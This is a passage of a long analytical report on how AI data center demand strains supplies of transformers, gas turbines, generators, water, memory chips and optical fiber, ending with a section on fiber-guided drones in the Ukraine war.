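Ukraine urgently needs large transformers because Russia has been bombing its substations since October 2022 and can destroy transformers much faster than factories can replace them. The American grid runs at 60 hertz and Ukraine's at 50, with different line voltages, so a transformer built for Virginia would not suit Kharkiv. Orders from the two countries could still compete for electrical steel and for time in the same factories, especially since the United States imports about 80% of its power transformers. Direct evidence that data center orders have delayed Ukrainian ones is hard to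 find.

### Gas turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. Heavy-duty turbines, which can produce hundreds of megawatts, are the cheapest choice for a large power plant. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, are smaller, cost more per megawatt and start within minutes. Scott Strazik, who runs the American manufacturer GE Vernova, expects aeroderivative turbines to benefit in the short term because data centers want power quickly, and heavy-duty turbines to be the preferred choice in the 2030s, according to Utility Dive.

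GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries build most of the world's large turbines. GE Vernova publishes the combined capacity of its firm orders and its slot reservations, which hold a place in production for customers who have not yet placed a firm order. The two latest figures in the table come from *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

| End of | GE Vernova's gas turbine orders and reservations |
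|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 116 GW |

The queue more than doubled in a year. In July 2026 the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, a wait of at least four and a half years. That is longer than the average wait for any kind of transformer, and a new gas plant needs both a turbine and a transformer.

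The data centers' share of the turbine queue is hard to measure. Strazik said the customers, who include data centers, are increasingly diverse. Utilities also order turbines partly to serve data centers, which Wood Mackenzie expects to account for 68% of the growth in American electricity demand from 2026 to 2030. Buyers in other countries have their own reasons to build gas plants. But AI fits the timing of turbine demand much better than that of transformer demand. GE Vernova's queue grew by 7 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025 and then by 16 to 21 gigawatts in each of the next three quarters, while hyperscalers were raising their budgets.

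In late October 2026 Strazik told investors that turbine orders and reservations had slowed, as Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. Company-wide orders nevertheless rose 96% from a year earlier to $29.3 billion, according to a German market report, *GE Vernova* (2026). ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) attributed the company's $197 billion order book mainly to data centers. The company-wide total can keep rising after new demand for turbines has weakened, because GE Vernova also sells transformers, switchgear and wind turbines, and because a reservation may add to the dollar total only when it becomes a firm order.

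The slowdown could mean that data center builders need fewer turbines than they thought, or that few customers want to commit to a machine that arrives in 2031. A fall in the price of new reservations would be a good sign of weaker demand, but in October 2025 new reservations carried higher prices than existing orders, according to the earnings call transcript in Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

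Prices per kilowatt are harder to determine, partly because manufacturers negotiate each sale privately and the mix of large and small turbines keeps changing. Cost estimates for whole data centers give a rough idea. Bernstein's 6% for generators and turbines comes to about $2,100 per kilowatt of data center capacity, and Van Nieuwerburgh's $0.4 billion of extra power infrastructure for a 200-megawatt campus comes to $2,000. Neither figure is the price of a turbine alone. If these costs rose 50%, they would add about $1,000 per kilowatt, or 2–3% of the cost of the data center. The same increase would raise a utility's costs by a much larger percentage, because power equipment is most of what it is buying.

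### The parts that jets and warships need

The gas in a modern turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal in its blades. The blades withstand the heat because air flows through tiny channels inside them and because foundries cast many of them as a single crystal of nickel alloy, with no boundaries between grains where the metal could slowly pull apart. Only a few companies, including Howmet and Precision Castparts, can make such castings in large numbers, and they supply makers of both jet engines and power turbines.

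Blades for heavy-duty gas turbines are much larger than those for aircraft engines, so they need bigger molds and furnaces. The two therefore compete more for alloy, ceramic materials, skilled workers and the foundry's investment budget than for the same casting line.

Aeroderivative turbines can share an aircraft engine's whole core, which contains the compressor, the combustor and the turbine that drives the compressor. GE's LM6000 generator uses the core of the CF6-80C2, an engine that powers older Boeing and Airbus jets and the US Air Force's C-5M transport. The LM2500, from the same family, drives the Navy's Arleigh Burke destroyers and also generates electricity on land. Some companies rebuild retired CF6 engines as generators, so airlines with older freighters can't strip those engines for spare parts.

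The Navy buys very little turbine capacity compared with a data center. An Arleigh Burke destroyer has four LM2500s that together produce about 75 megawatts. If the Navy orders two destroyers a year, it needs eight engines producing about 150 megawatts, less than one of the campuses Van Nieuwerburgh describes would draw. A manufacturer could overlook the Navy's orders among a much larger volume of commercial ones, but it could also fill them with little effort if the government insisted.

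Documented cases of an airline or navy getting an engine late because of a data center are hard to find. Airlines have had trouble getting engines and spare parts, but the trouble began after the pandemic, when foundries had laid off skilled workers, and worsened in 2023, when Pratt & Whitney recalled engines that contained contaminated metal powder. GE Vernova's order book grew sharply only two years later. As with transformers, AI could prolong a shortage that it did not start. This is most likely with aeroderivative turbines, and longer repair times for CF6 engines would be an early sign.

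### Diesel generators

When the grid fails, a data center's batteries power it for a few minutes until the diesel generators start. A 200-megawatt campus that backed up its whole load with 3-megawatt generators would need 67 of them, plus spares. A hospital may need only a few generators, but it can't open without them.

Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce are among the main suppliers of backup generators. Rolls-Royce's mtu engines also power warships and armored vehicles. The overlap with data centers is greatest for ships, because some engine series are used in both. A Leopard 2 tank's engine produces about 1.1 megawatts and has a different design from a 3-megawatt generator engine, so data center orders can't directly reduce the supply of tank engines. They could still compete with tank engines for capacity at the suppliers of castings, fuel injectors and turbochargers.

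There is less evidence of a shortage of backup generators than of transformers. Wood Mackenzie's waits of 18 to 36 months are for critical electrical components in general. Its forecast for automatic transfer switches, which move a building from the grid to its generators, is a better guide to demand. Wood Mackenzie expects hyperscalers to need 4,698 of these switches in 2030, compared with 786 in 2025. If their generator orders grew as fast, hospitals and shipyards would face much more competition for generators within a few years.

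Strazik thinks mobile gas generators and fuel cells could eventually replace diesel generators as backup at data centers and other large sites. That would leave more diesel engines for hospitals and ships, but it would also make data centers' backup power more dependent on the gas supply.

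## Water

Manufacturers can ship transformers overseas, but water is rarely moved far because it is heavy and cheap. A data center therefore takes its cooling water from the same rivers, reservoirs and wells as its neighbors. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an estimate that public water systems supply 97% of the water that American data centers use on site.

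Price matters less for water than for chips or fiber. Utilities mostly set rates to recover their costs, and some charge large users less per gallon to attract industry. When demand approaches what the system can deliver, the utility may leave the rate unchanged and instead refuse new connections or ask for a bigger pipe or treatment plant. Where users pump their own groundwater, higher demand lowers the water level in wells. Who may take water from a river or aquifer depends on state law. According to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, western states generally give priority to whoever claimed the water first, while eastern states let landowners beside a river make reasonable use of it.

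Water supply also grows slowly. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center in Indiana that may not run at full capacity until 2031, when the local system can deliver the 8 million gallons a day it needs. A town that needs a new water source may wait 20 years or more.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Published figures for water "use" often mix two quantities. Withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a source. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, usually because it evaporates. *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* (Rogoway, 2022) cites city records showing that Google used 355 million gallons in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. Google (2023) says it consumed almost 275 million. Both figures can be right if Google discharged the other roughly 80 million gallons as wastewater.

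*How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collects figures for 65 facilities worldwide, most or all of them probably large. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, and individual facilities ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million. A typical facility consumed 74% of the water it withdrew. Homes consume only 5–15%, because most of their water returns through the sewers.

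Those figures cover direct use, which is mainly for cooling. Data centers also use water indirectly, through power plants. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water to condense their steam, and the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation. *Arizona data centers drive up water demand* (Hager, 2026) reported that data centers in the Phoenix area use fairly little water on site and much more through the electricity they buy.

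### Cooling with water or with electricity

Heat leaves a data center in two steps. First, air or a closed loop of liquid carries it away from the computers. The loop reuses the same liquid, so this step consumes almost no water. Second, the building releases the heat outdoors. An evaporative system evaporates water in a cooling tower or on wet pads, which removes a lot of heat with little electricity. A dry system blows outdoor air over radiators, which needs no water but more electricity, especially in hot weather.

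A company that advertises "closed-loop" cooling may be describing only the loop that cools its servers. The Indiana data center has such a loop, but it still reserved the 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in hot weather. Newer hardware may reduce this need. Nvidia's Rubin processors can run with liquid as warm as 113°F, which dry coolers can provide even in warm climates.

Han and colleagues compared two Nevada data centers owned by the same company and found that the one with mostly dry cooling used 6.4–10.2% more electricity for the same computing than the one that relied on evaporation. Local climate and building design may explain some of the difference.

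A site whose computers draw 100 megawatts all year would consume about 260 million gallons of water a year with evaporative cooling, if it matched the 2024 averages of the largest water user in Han and colleagues' sample. That user consumed 1.13 liters for every kilowatt-hour its computers used and needed 9% more electricity for cooling and other overheads. A dry version of the site would consume almost no water, but at the Nevada ratios it would need another 61–97 million kilowatt-hours a year. The table applies ITIF's figures for the water that power plants consume.

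| Source of the extra electricity | Gallons per kWh | Extra water at power plants (million gallons) | Net water saved by dry cooling (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California grid | 0.13 | 8–13 | 247–252 |
| US coal, gas and nuclear plants | 0.47 | 29–46 | 214–231 |
| US average including hydropower | 1.15 | 70–112 | 148–190 |
| Pacific Northwest grid | 2.1 | 128–205 | 55–132 |

Dry cooling saves water in every case, though in the Pacific Northwest the water used to generate its electricity could cancel more than three-quarters of the saving. It also moves the remaining consumption from a town's drinking water to rivers and reservoirs that may be far away.

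Evaporating water for cooling costs less than the extra electricity needed to cool without it. At about $5 per thousand gallons, the rate one Georgia county charged a data center, 260 million gallons would cost $1.3 million a year. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost $3.7–5.8 million. A builder who considered only these costs would choose evaporation even in a desert, so any limit on water use has to come from the utility or the state.

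### The hottest days

A water system needs pipes, pumps and treatment plants big enough for its busiest day. One AI data center in Wisconsin asked for 700,000 gallons a day, although it expected to average only about 23,000. The utility has to keep that full capacity available, which is about 30 times the data center's expected average. Ordinary customers together use 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on the busiest day.

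Han and colleagues estimate that a site with 100 megawatts of computers and evaporative cooling needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. In the last federal survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people averaged 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. Data centers also tend to request more than they expect to need, in case of a heat wave or later growth. Some of the scarcity therefore comes from reservations, as it does with memory chips.

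If water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level, American data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity through 2030. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million. Han and colleagues value the new capacity at $7–58 billion. If water use per unit of computing fell by 10% a year, data centers would need 227 to 604 million gallons a day. In either case, the cost would be small next to the hyperscalers' budgets, and some of them do pay. One company pledged up to $400 million for public water systems near its Louisiana data centers. A small town would find it much harder to pay for its own upgrade.

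### Local cases

The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,200 people, has some of the best records of data center water use. Google's use there rose from 104 million gallons in 2012 to 434 million in 2024, according to city data in Ehrlich's *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (2026). In 2025 Google used nearly 550 million gallons, almost 40% of the city's consumption, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026).

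Google's share in 2024 is less clear. Ehrlich puts it at a third, but the City of The Dalles' *2024 Drinking Water Quality Report* (2025) gives total deliveries of 1.62 billion gallons, which would put Google's share at 27%. Leaks probably explain the difference, since the city lost 17.5% of its water that year. If the 1.62 billion includes those losses, customers received about 1.34 billion gallons, of which Google took 32%.

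Columbia Community Connection's *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild* (2026) reports that a typical household's monthly bill may rise from $55 to about $152 by 2044. (Oregon Public Broadcasting first reported that rates would rise by 7% by 2036, then corrected the figure to 99%.)

The mayor of The Dalles, Richard Mays, says Google is "really not a factor" in a plan to more than triple the city's reservoir, but John DeVoe of the environmental group WaterWatch of Oregon calls Google the obvious driver of demand (Ehrlich, 2026, *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*).

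The spending plan partly supports both of them. Of the $259 million, $147 million is for replacing a treatment plant about 75 years old and a main pipeline about 80 years old, which the city would have to do even without Google. But the city also plans to enlarge the plant, and it forecasts that commercial and industrial demand will rise from 2.6 to 5.7 million gallons a day by 2044 while household demand barely grows.

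Google also spent about $28.5 million on water and sewer works and gave the city groundwater rights that came with a former aluminum smelter. Tax agreements tied largely to its data centers should bring in about $3 million a year for water, or 23% of the plan's cost over 20 years. The city said that without Google's money it would have had to raise water revenue by 23–27% in 2025, instead of 7.3%.

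Google may pay far less per gallon of water than households do. Columbia Community Connection expects the company to pay "more than $1 million" a year if its use reaches 1.4 billion gallons. If the bill is close to $1 million, Google would pay about 70 cents per thousand gallons, while a household using 8,000 gallons a month pays almost $7 per thousand. The household figure includes fixed charges, but they may not explain a tenfold gap.

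The Dalles has enough water today. Its worst groundwater problems came before the data centers. The state declared the area's groundwater critical in 1959, a year after the smelter opened, and levels began to recover only after the smelter closed in 2000.

In 2025, a data center developer in Newton County, Georgia, asked for about 6 million gallons of water a day, more than the county's system could supply. Unless the county finds outside money, upgrades for new industrial users and future growth could raise water rates by 33% over two years, compared with a usual rise of about 2% a year.

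Utility records from West Des Moines, Iowa, show how seasonal a data center's water use can be. A hyperscale data center was the utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025, and in its busiest month it used 4.3 times its monthly average. In 2022 the utility said it would consider new data centers only if they could significantly reduce their peak use.

A case in Fayette County, Georgia, drew more attention but is weaker evidence of crowding out. Residents complained of low pressure, and the county found that it had not been billing two water connections to a campus owned by the developer QTS. Tom's Hardware reports that the county charged QTS $147,474 for about 29 million gallons and did not fine it. According to TechRadar's *One of the biggest data center projects in the US*, QTS took the water over 15 months and says the water was for construction, not cooling. That averages about 64,000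 gallons a day, roughly half of what the median facility in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample withdraws. Drawing water much faster for a short time could have lowered the pressure, but drought was also straining the county's supply.

In some other places, data centers have little effect on the water supply. The City of Hillsboro, also in Oregon, says they use 1.76% of its water. The city can treat 41.7 million gallons a day and needs about 30 million on the day of highest demand.

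The European cases concern limits on future use more than measured shortages. Thames Water, Britain's largest water utility, has reportedly discussed restricting data centers' water use during the hottest periods. In Horndal, Sweden, residents worried about a nearby lake, and Google designed the data center it began building there in June 2026 to use air cooling, according to PPC Land.

There seems to be no documented case of a data center reducing a military base's water supply. A base that buys water from a town's utility would face the same peak-day limits as the town.

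### The national total and why people dispute it

The most widely used national estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023 and that their electricity accounted for another 211 billion. The laboratory's 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), revises the electricity figures but has no section on water.

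Company reports suggest that the direct figure is about right. Five hyperscalers that Han and colleagues examined, which have 86% of hyperscale computing, consumed 8.3 billion gallons of water in 2024. Seven companies that rent out data center space, which have 22% of that market, consumed 2.5 billion. Scaling each group up to its whole market gives a total of about 21 billion gallons.

The indirect figure probably overstates what data centers cause, because it includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, most of which would happen anyway. Applying ITIF's rate for coal, gas and nuclear plants to the 192 billion kilowatt-hours that data centers used in 2024 gives about 90 billion gallons of indirect use. That would make the total around 110 billion gallons, four-fifths of it indirect. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes a similar estimate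 of about 300 billion liters (79 billion gallons) for 472 large data centers, roughly three-quarters of it tied to electricity.

ITIF calculates that even the higher total of 228 billion gallons is less than 1% of national water consumption. The Congressional Research Service's figure of about 2% for direct use alone is far too high, because it implies that the whole country consumes only about 850 billion gallons a year. Irrigation accounts for 43% of American water withdrawals and power plants for 42.5%. Food and drink factories use roughly 530 billion gallons a year. Google compares its 2021 consumption in The Dalles to that of three large cherry farms.

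ITIF concludes that the country has no universal water problem and that opponents of AI often use water as a convenient argument against data centers. It also points out that new cooling systems can reduce direct consumption to almost nothing. ITIF is right about national totals, at least for now. Han and colleagues expect data centers to directly consume 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030 if efficiency does not improve, which would be 4–7% of what customers of public water systems consume.

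Data centers' small share of national water use does little to help Newton County, and ITIF itself accepts that some regions have serious problems. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) adds that residents may have to pay for upgrades that developers need.

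Hyperscalers also try to offset their water use. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says its projects returned 7.7 billion gallons to 97 watersheds in 2025, about 78% of the fresh water it consumed. Such projects can help a river, but they don't add capacity to a town's treatment plant. Where the plant is too small, a builder may switch to dry cooling, which appears to need almost no water. Han and colleagues argue that this view overlooks the added load on the power grid, because dry cooling needs the most extra electricity on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are running too.

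## How long the shortages may last

The shortages of fiber, memory and power equipment should end sooner than a water shortage, which may leave a town waiting 20 years for a new source. Companies can build more factories, and many are doing so. But a factory begun after prices jumped in early 2026 will make little before 2028, and its owner has to guess what customers will pay by then.

### New factories and when they open

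Preform plants are among the quickest to build. Construction takes about 18 to 24 months, and reaching useful output takes a little longer. DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer FiberHome is expanding its production of preforms and specialty fiber. Companies from other industries, including the machine maker Han's Laser, are entering the business.

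A memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build, according to CSIS. Clean rooms are the main bottleneck. Micron broke ground on its first new Idaho factory in September 2022 and expects the first wafers in mid-2027. In March 2026 it finished buying an existing factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, and it expects meaningful shipments from there around mid-2027 too. It expects a new NAND factory in Singapore in the second half of 2028, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026).

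SK hynix plans to bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4 (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). Its target for the first clean room at its new site in Yongin, South Korea, is February 2027 (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). NAND makers can also increase output by upgrading their existing factories, and Khan (2026), in *Korean, US And Japanese Suppliers Race To Upgrade Fabs*, expects these upgrades to ease the NAND shortage by late 2027.

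Transformer plants are far cheaper. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a factory in South Boston, Virginia, which POWER expects to be the country's largest for big power transformers. Siemens Energy has raised its commitment to a plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, to $421 million, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. Extending an old plant can cost much less. Virginia Transformer expects to raise output in Georgia by 70% for $40 million.

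Turbine makers are expanding more cautiously. GE Vernova aims to raise production from about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 24 in 2028. Even at the higher rate, the 116 gigawatts in its queue in June 2026 would take almost five years to build.

| Product | New capacity | Opening | Forecast of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fiber | FiberHome and new entrants in China | Probably 2027–2028 | 2028 (TrendForce) |
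| DRAM and HBM | SK hynix, M15X | Full capacity by end of 2026 | From 2027 to after 2030, depending on the forecaster |
| DRAM and HBM | SK hynix, Yongin | First clean room by February 2027 | Same |
| DRAM | Micron, Idaho (first factory) and Tongluo | Mid-2027 | Same |
| DRAM | Micron, Idaho (second factory) | Late 2028 | Same |
| NAND | Micron, Singapore | Second half of 2028 | Late 2027 |
| Large transformers | Siemens Energy, Charlotte | Early 2027 | Shortfall down to 5% by 2030 (Wood Mackenzie) |
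| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Virginia | 2028 | Same |
| Three-phase transformers | Eaton, South Carolina | 2027 | Shortage likely to worsen (Wood Mackenzie) |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, existing factories | 24 GW a year by 2028 | None given; new reservations are for 2031 |

A factory's opening date usually means the date of its first wafers or first finished unit. Micron's chief executive has said that new factories begin to matter to supply a few quarters after initial output, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026). The Idaho factory will therefore add little supply before 2028.

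### Sellers and analysts disagree about memory

Memory makers expect a longer shortage than most analysts do. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. *Samsung* (Chen, 2026) reports that Samsung expects it to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028. Micron can't predict when supply will catch up.

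TrendForce expects prices to stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Counterpoint's Hwang also puts the turning point in 2028 (Hwang, 2026, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*). The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

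Memory can stay expensive even after its price stabilizes. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts of price increases for the four quarters of 2027: 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5%. The midpoints compound to about 19% over the year, which would leave conventional DRAM at roughly 6.6 times its mid-2025 price. Prices would then have to fall by about 85% to return to the mid-2025 level.

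Memory makers have a reason to predict a long shortage, because they are selling five-year contracts and a customer who expected cheap memory in 2028 would be less likely to sign one. They also see orders that analysts don't, but those orders may exaggerate demand. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) reports that customers receive about half of the DRAM they request. According to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), SK hynix says customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply. A buyer who expects to get half may ask for double, and a buyer who asks two suppliers for the same chips appears in both order books.

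TrendForce badly underestimated the price increases of late 2025, so its forecast of relief also deserves some caution. The two sides' forecasts for 2027 are closer than they appear in the headlines. SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25% that year, apparently counting only the demand that suppliers can meet, and Micron's estimate of growth in shipments for 2026 was nearly as high. Supply growth will therefore hardly speed up in 2027, and 2028 looks like the earliest year ordinary buyers would notice much relief.

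### Why suppliers hesitate

Memory makers can easily afford to build factories. SK hynix's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 alone would pay for three that cost $20 billion each. The risk is that a factory opens too late to benefit from the shortage. Suppose a $20 billion factory earns $10 billion a year during a shortage and $1 billion a year afterwards. It would earn back its cost in two years if it opened two years before the shortage ended, but would need 20 years if it opened just after.

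Each maker also lowers the price of its own chips when it builds a new factory. Suppose one of three equal producers makes 15% more chips, which adds 5% to world output. With a demand elasticity of 0.4, the price falls by about 12%, so the company earns almost the same revenue and still has to pay for the factory. It may build anyway, because its rivals might. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) describes the makers as exercising "deliberate capacity discipline" after past slumps.

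*SK하이닉스 "수요 예상 못 미치면 투자·생산계획 탄력 조정* (권, 2026) reports that SK hynix is building factory shells early but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. The company also checks whether its customers can finance their own plans. Its announced factories are therefore more an option to expand than a commitment to do so.

Falling demand has hurt makers of power equipment too. GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in December 2017, after demand for gas turbines collapsed. Transformer makers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American factories since 2023. That is only about a tenth of what data centers spend on electrical equipment in a single year, according to the higher of the two published estimates.

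### Two earlier gluts

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber because they expected traffic to grow much faster than it did. The research firm TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that less than 3% of the fiber in American long-distance networks was in use. Corning's sales fell from $7.1 billion in 2000 to $3.2 billion in 2002, and it lost $5.5 billion in 2001.

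Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed more than $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The Singaporean company ST Telemedia later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million. Buyers like this could sell capacity cheaply because earlier shareholders and lenders had paid for most of the construction. Internet companies benefited for years, and by 2005 Google was looking for unused fiber to buy.

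The memory slump was shorter. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* puts inventories at 31 weeks of supply in early 2023. Micron's revenue fell by half in fiscal 2023, to $15.5 billion, and the company lost $5.8 billion. Makers of phones, PCs and servers got cheap memory chips, but the memory makers cut production, and inventories were back to normal by 2024. The memory makers had also put off investment, which made the next shortage worse.

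Cable in the ground keeps working whoever owns it, while a factory owner can switch off the machines. Fiber stayed cheap because its owners could not gain much by withdrawing it. A surplus of factories tends to last only until the owners cut output or go bankrupt. If AI investment collapsed, a surplus of finished data centers, power lines and installed cable would be more likely to last, as the fiber surplus did after 2001, while a surplus of memory would be more likely to end in production cuts, as it did in 2023.

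### Who can use the new capacity

McCormick and Zoffer argue that AI companies are paying to expand supply that everyone will use later. The opposing view is that the new factories make specialized products, or that AI companies have already reserved the output. Which view is right depends on the product.

DRAM makers can switch wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, but stacking and packaging capacity is harder to reuse. Another issue of TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* argues that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity. If a maker designs a stack for one customer's processor, it can't simply sell the surplus to someone else.

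Reserved capacity is a bigger obstacle for now. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. SK hynix's agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and with the deals it is negotiating, it considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that the supply gap is set to worsen in 2027 as makers sign more of these agreements.

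Suppose output grows from 100 units to 125 while the share under contract rises from 20% to 60%. The open market shrinks from 80 units to 50. Buyers there may lose less than this, because customers who sign contracts, including some phone makers and car suppliers, also take their demand out of the open market. The remaining buyers lose out to the extent that contract holders have reserved more than they used to buy.

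The same contracts are also the best evidence that AI demand pays for new capacity. Micron says they give it more confidence to invest. Customers have backed them with $32 billion in deposits and other commitments (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*), more than the $25 billion Micron plans to invest in the first half of fiscal 2027. Without take-or-pay contracts, Micron would probably have built less.

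Even so, memory may not end up cheaper than it would have been without AI. Micron expects its average cost per unit of DRAM to rise, because newer products are more complex and new factories are expensive. Part of that increase comes from HBM making up more of its DRAM output, so the cost of an ordinary chip may rise less. Past booms usually ended with lower costs as well as lower prices, but this one might not.

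Transformers fit the optimistic case better in one respect, because utilities can use nearly everything the new plants will make, including the large units from Virginia and Charlotte. Eaton's three-phase transformers suit factories and vehicle-charging stations as well as data centers. But AI demand is only part of the reason for the expansion. The shortage began before AI companies' orders mattered, and manufacturers were also responding to aging grids, new power plants and government incentives.

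New fiber capacity should also be widely useful. Broadband companies can use drone-grade A2 fiber in place of ordinary fiber, so a surplus of A2 would help them. A surplus of ordinary fiber would do little for drone makers. For buyers other than AI data centers, preforms for A2 are therefore the most useful investment, and fiber designed only for data centers would help less. Chinese plants can't supply American rural projects that have to buy domestic fiber.

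### If AI spending fell sharply

Memory prices would probably fall first and furthest. If makers moved all their HBM wafers to ordinary DRAM, its supply would grow by about 30%. With a demand elasticity of 0.4, that alone would cut the price roughly in half, and hyperscalers buying fewer ordinary servers would lower it further. In July 2026, investors were already worried that record spending could lead to oversupply by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

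Small buyers without contracts would then be better off than many of the large ones. Large buyers whose contracts set price floors would keep paying far more than the market price, and those that no longer needed the chips might resell them if their contracts allowed it. SK hynix would leave clean rooms unopened and other chipmakers would cut production, so the lowest prices might last only a year or two. A weapons maker that needs an old type of chip would gain less, because chipmakers would have no more reason than before to keep producing it.

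The fiber shortage would also depend on the war. Data centers explain only part of the shortfall that TrendForce forecast for 2026, so a fall in AI spending might lower prices without ending the shortage. If the fighting also stopped as the new preform plants opened, prices could fall back toward their early 2025 lows. Broadband companies would benefit, and the newest preform makers would be the most likely to fail.

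If data center construction slowed, large transformers would stay scarce for longer than memory because utilities would still have to replace old units. Developers would give up the factory slots they had bought before choosing a site, which might shorten the queue by some months. Shortages of three-phase units and switchgear would ease much more, because data centers account for most of the growth that forecasters expect there. Factories and charging companies could buy this equipment sooner, perhaps at a discount from builders who have some in storage.

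How far turbine orders fell would depend on the utilities. Many of them are ordering gas plants partly to serve data centers, so they might cancel alongside the hyperscalers. Buyers with other reasons to build would move up the queue and could get turbines well before 2031. But manufacturers have added so little capacity that a lasting glut of new turbines seems unlikely.

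## Fiber-guided drones in Ukraine and Russia

New preform plants may ease the fiber shortage around 2028, but the armies fighting in Ukraine can't wait that long because their drones use up fiber every day. The price they paid rose about sixfold in the first months of 2026. Both armies have looked for ways to avoid the expense, but they were already changing their drones and tactics, so the price increase explains only part of what has happened at the front since.

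### How a fiber drone gets past jamming

Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera, which is why soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. It is usually near whatever it protects, so the noise grows stronger as the drone approaches its target, while the pilot's signal grows weaker. Many drones therefore lose contact in the last seconds of flight.

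A fiber-guided drone replaces the radio with a spool of bare optical fiber and a converter that turns the camera's signal into light. The drone carries the spool, so it doesn't have to drag the whole length of fiber through the air. The link is immune to jamming and works behind hills and close to the ground, where radio often fails. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), Russia's Prince Vandal drone has a range of up to 40 km and often waits in ambush for a target. Durfee's *On 'FIRMS' Ground* puts the usual reach of radio drones at no more than 10 km behind the front line and that of fiber-guided drones at 20 km, or 40 km in good conditions.

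The plastic-coated fiber weighs a little under 70 grams per kilometer, so 20 km weighs about 1.4 kg and 50 km about 3.4 kg, without the reel. Odessa Journal reports that this weight forces designers to shrink the warhead or build a larger, less agile drone. In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, the analyst Samuel Bendett says the drones' size and slowness make them vulnerable to gunfire and physical barriers. A Ukrainian soldier also complains about how long the drones take to prepare.

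Winding the fiber is the hardest part of making a spool. A kink, an uneven layer or too much tension can ruin the spool, and the defect may not show until the drone is in the air.

### From Kursk to the whole front

UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* describes sporadic use of the drones from 2022 and active use from 2024, while 404 Media dates Russia's first deployments to 2023. Russia first used them in large numbers in the Kursk campaign, where Ukrainian trucks were easy to find because the troops depended on one supply route. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and that the drones were one reason it withdrew in March 2025.

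Durfee looked for the effect in satellite data by measuring how far war-related fires were from the front line. The median distance from May to September rose from 12.3 km in 2024 to 19 km in 2025. He acknowledges that other long-range weapons could have caused some of that change.

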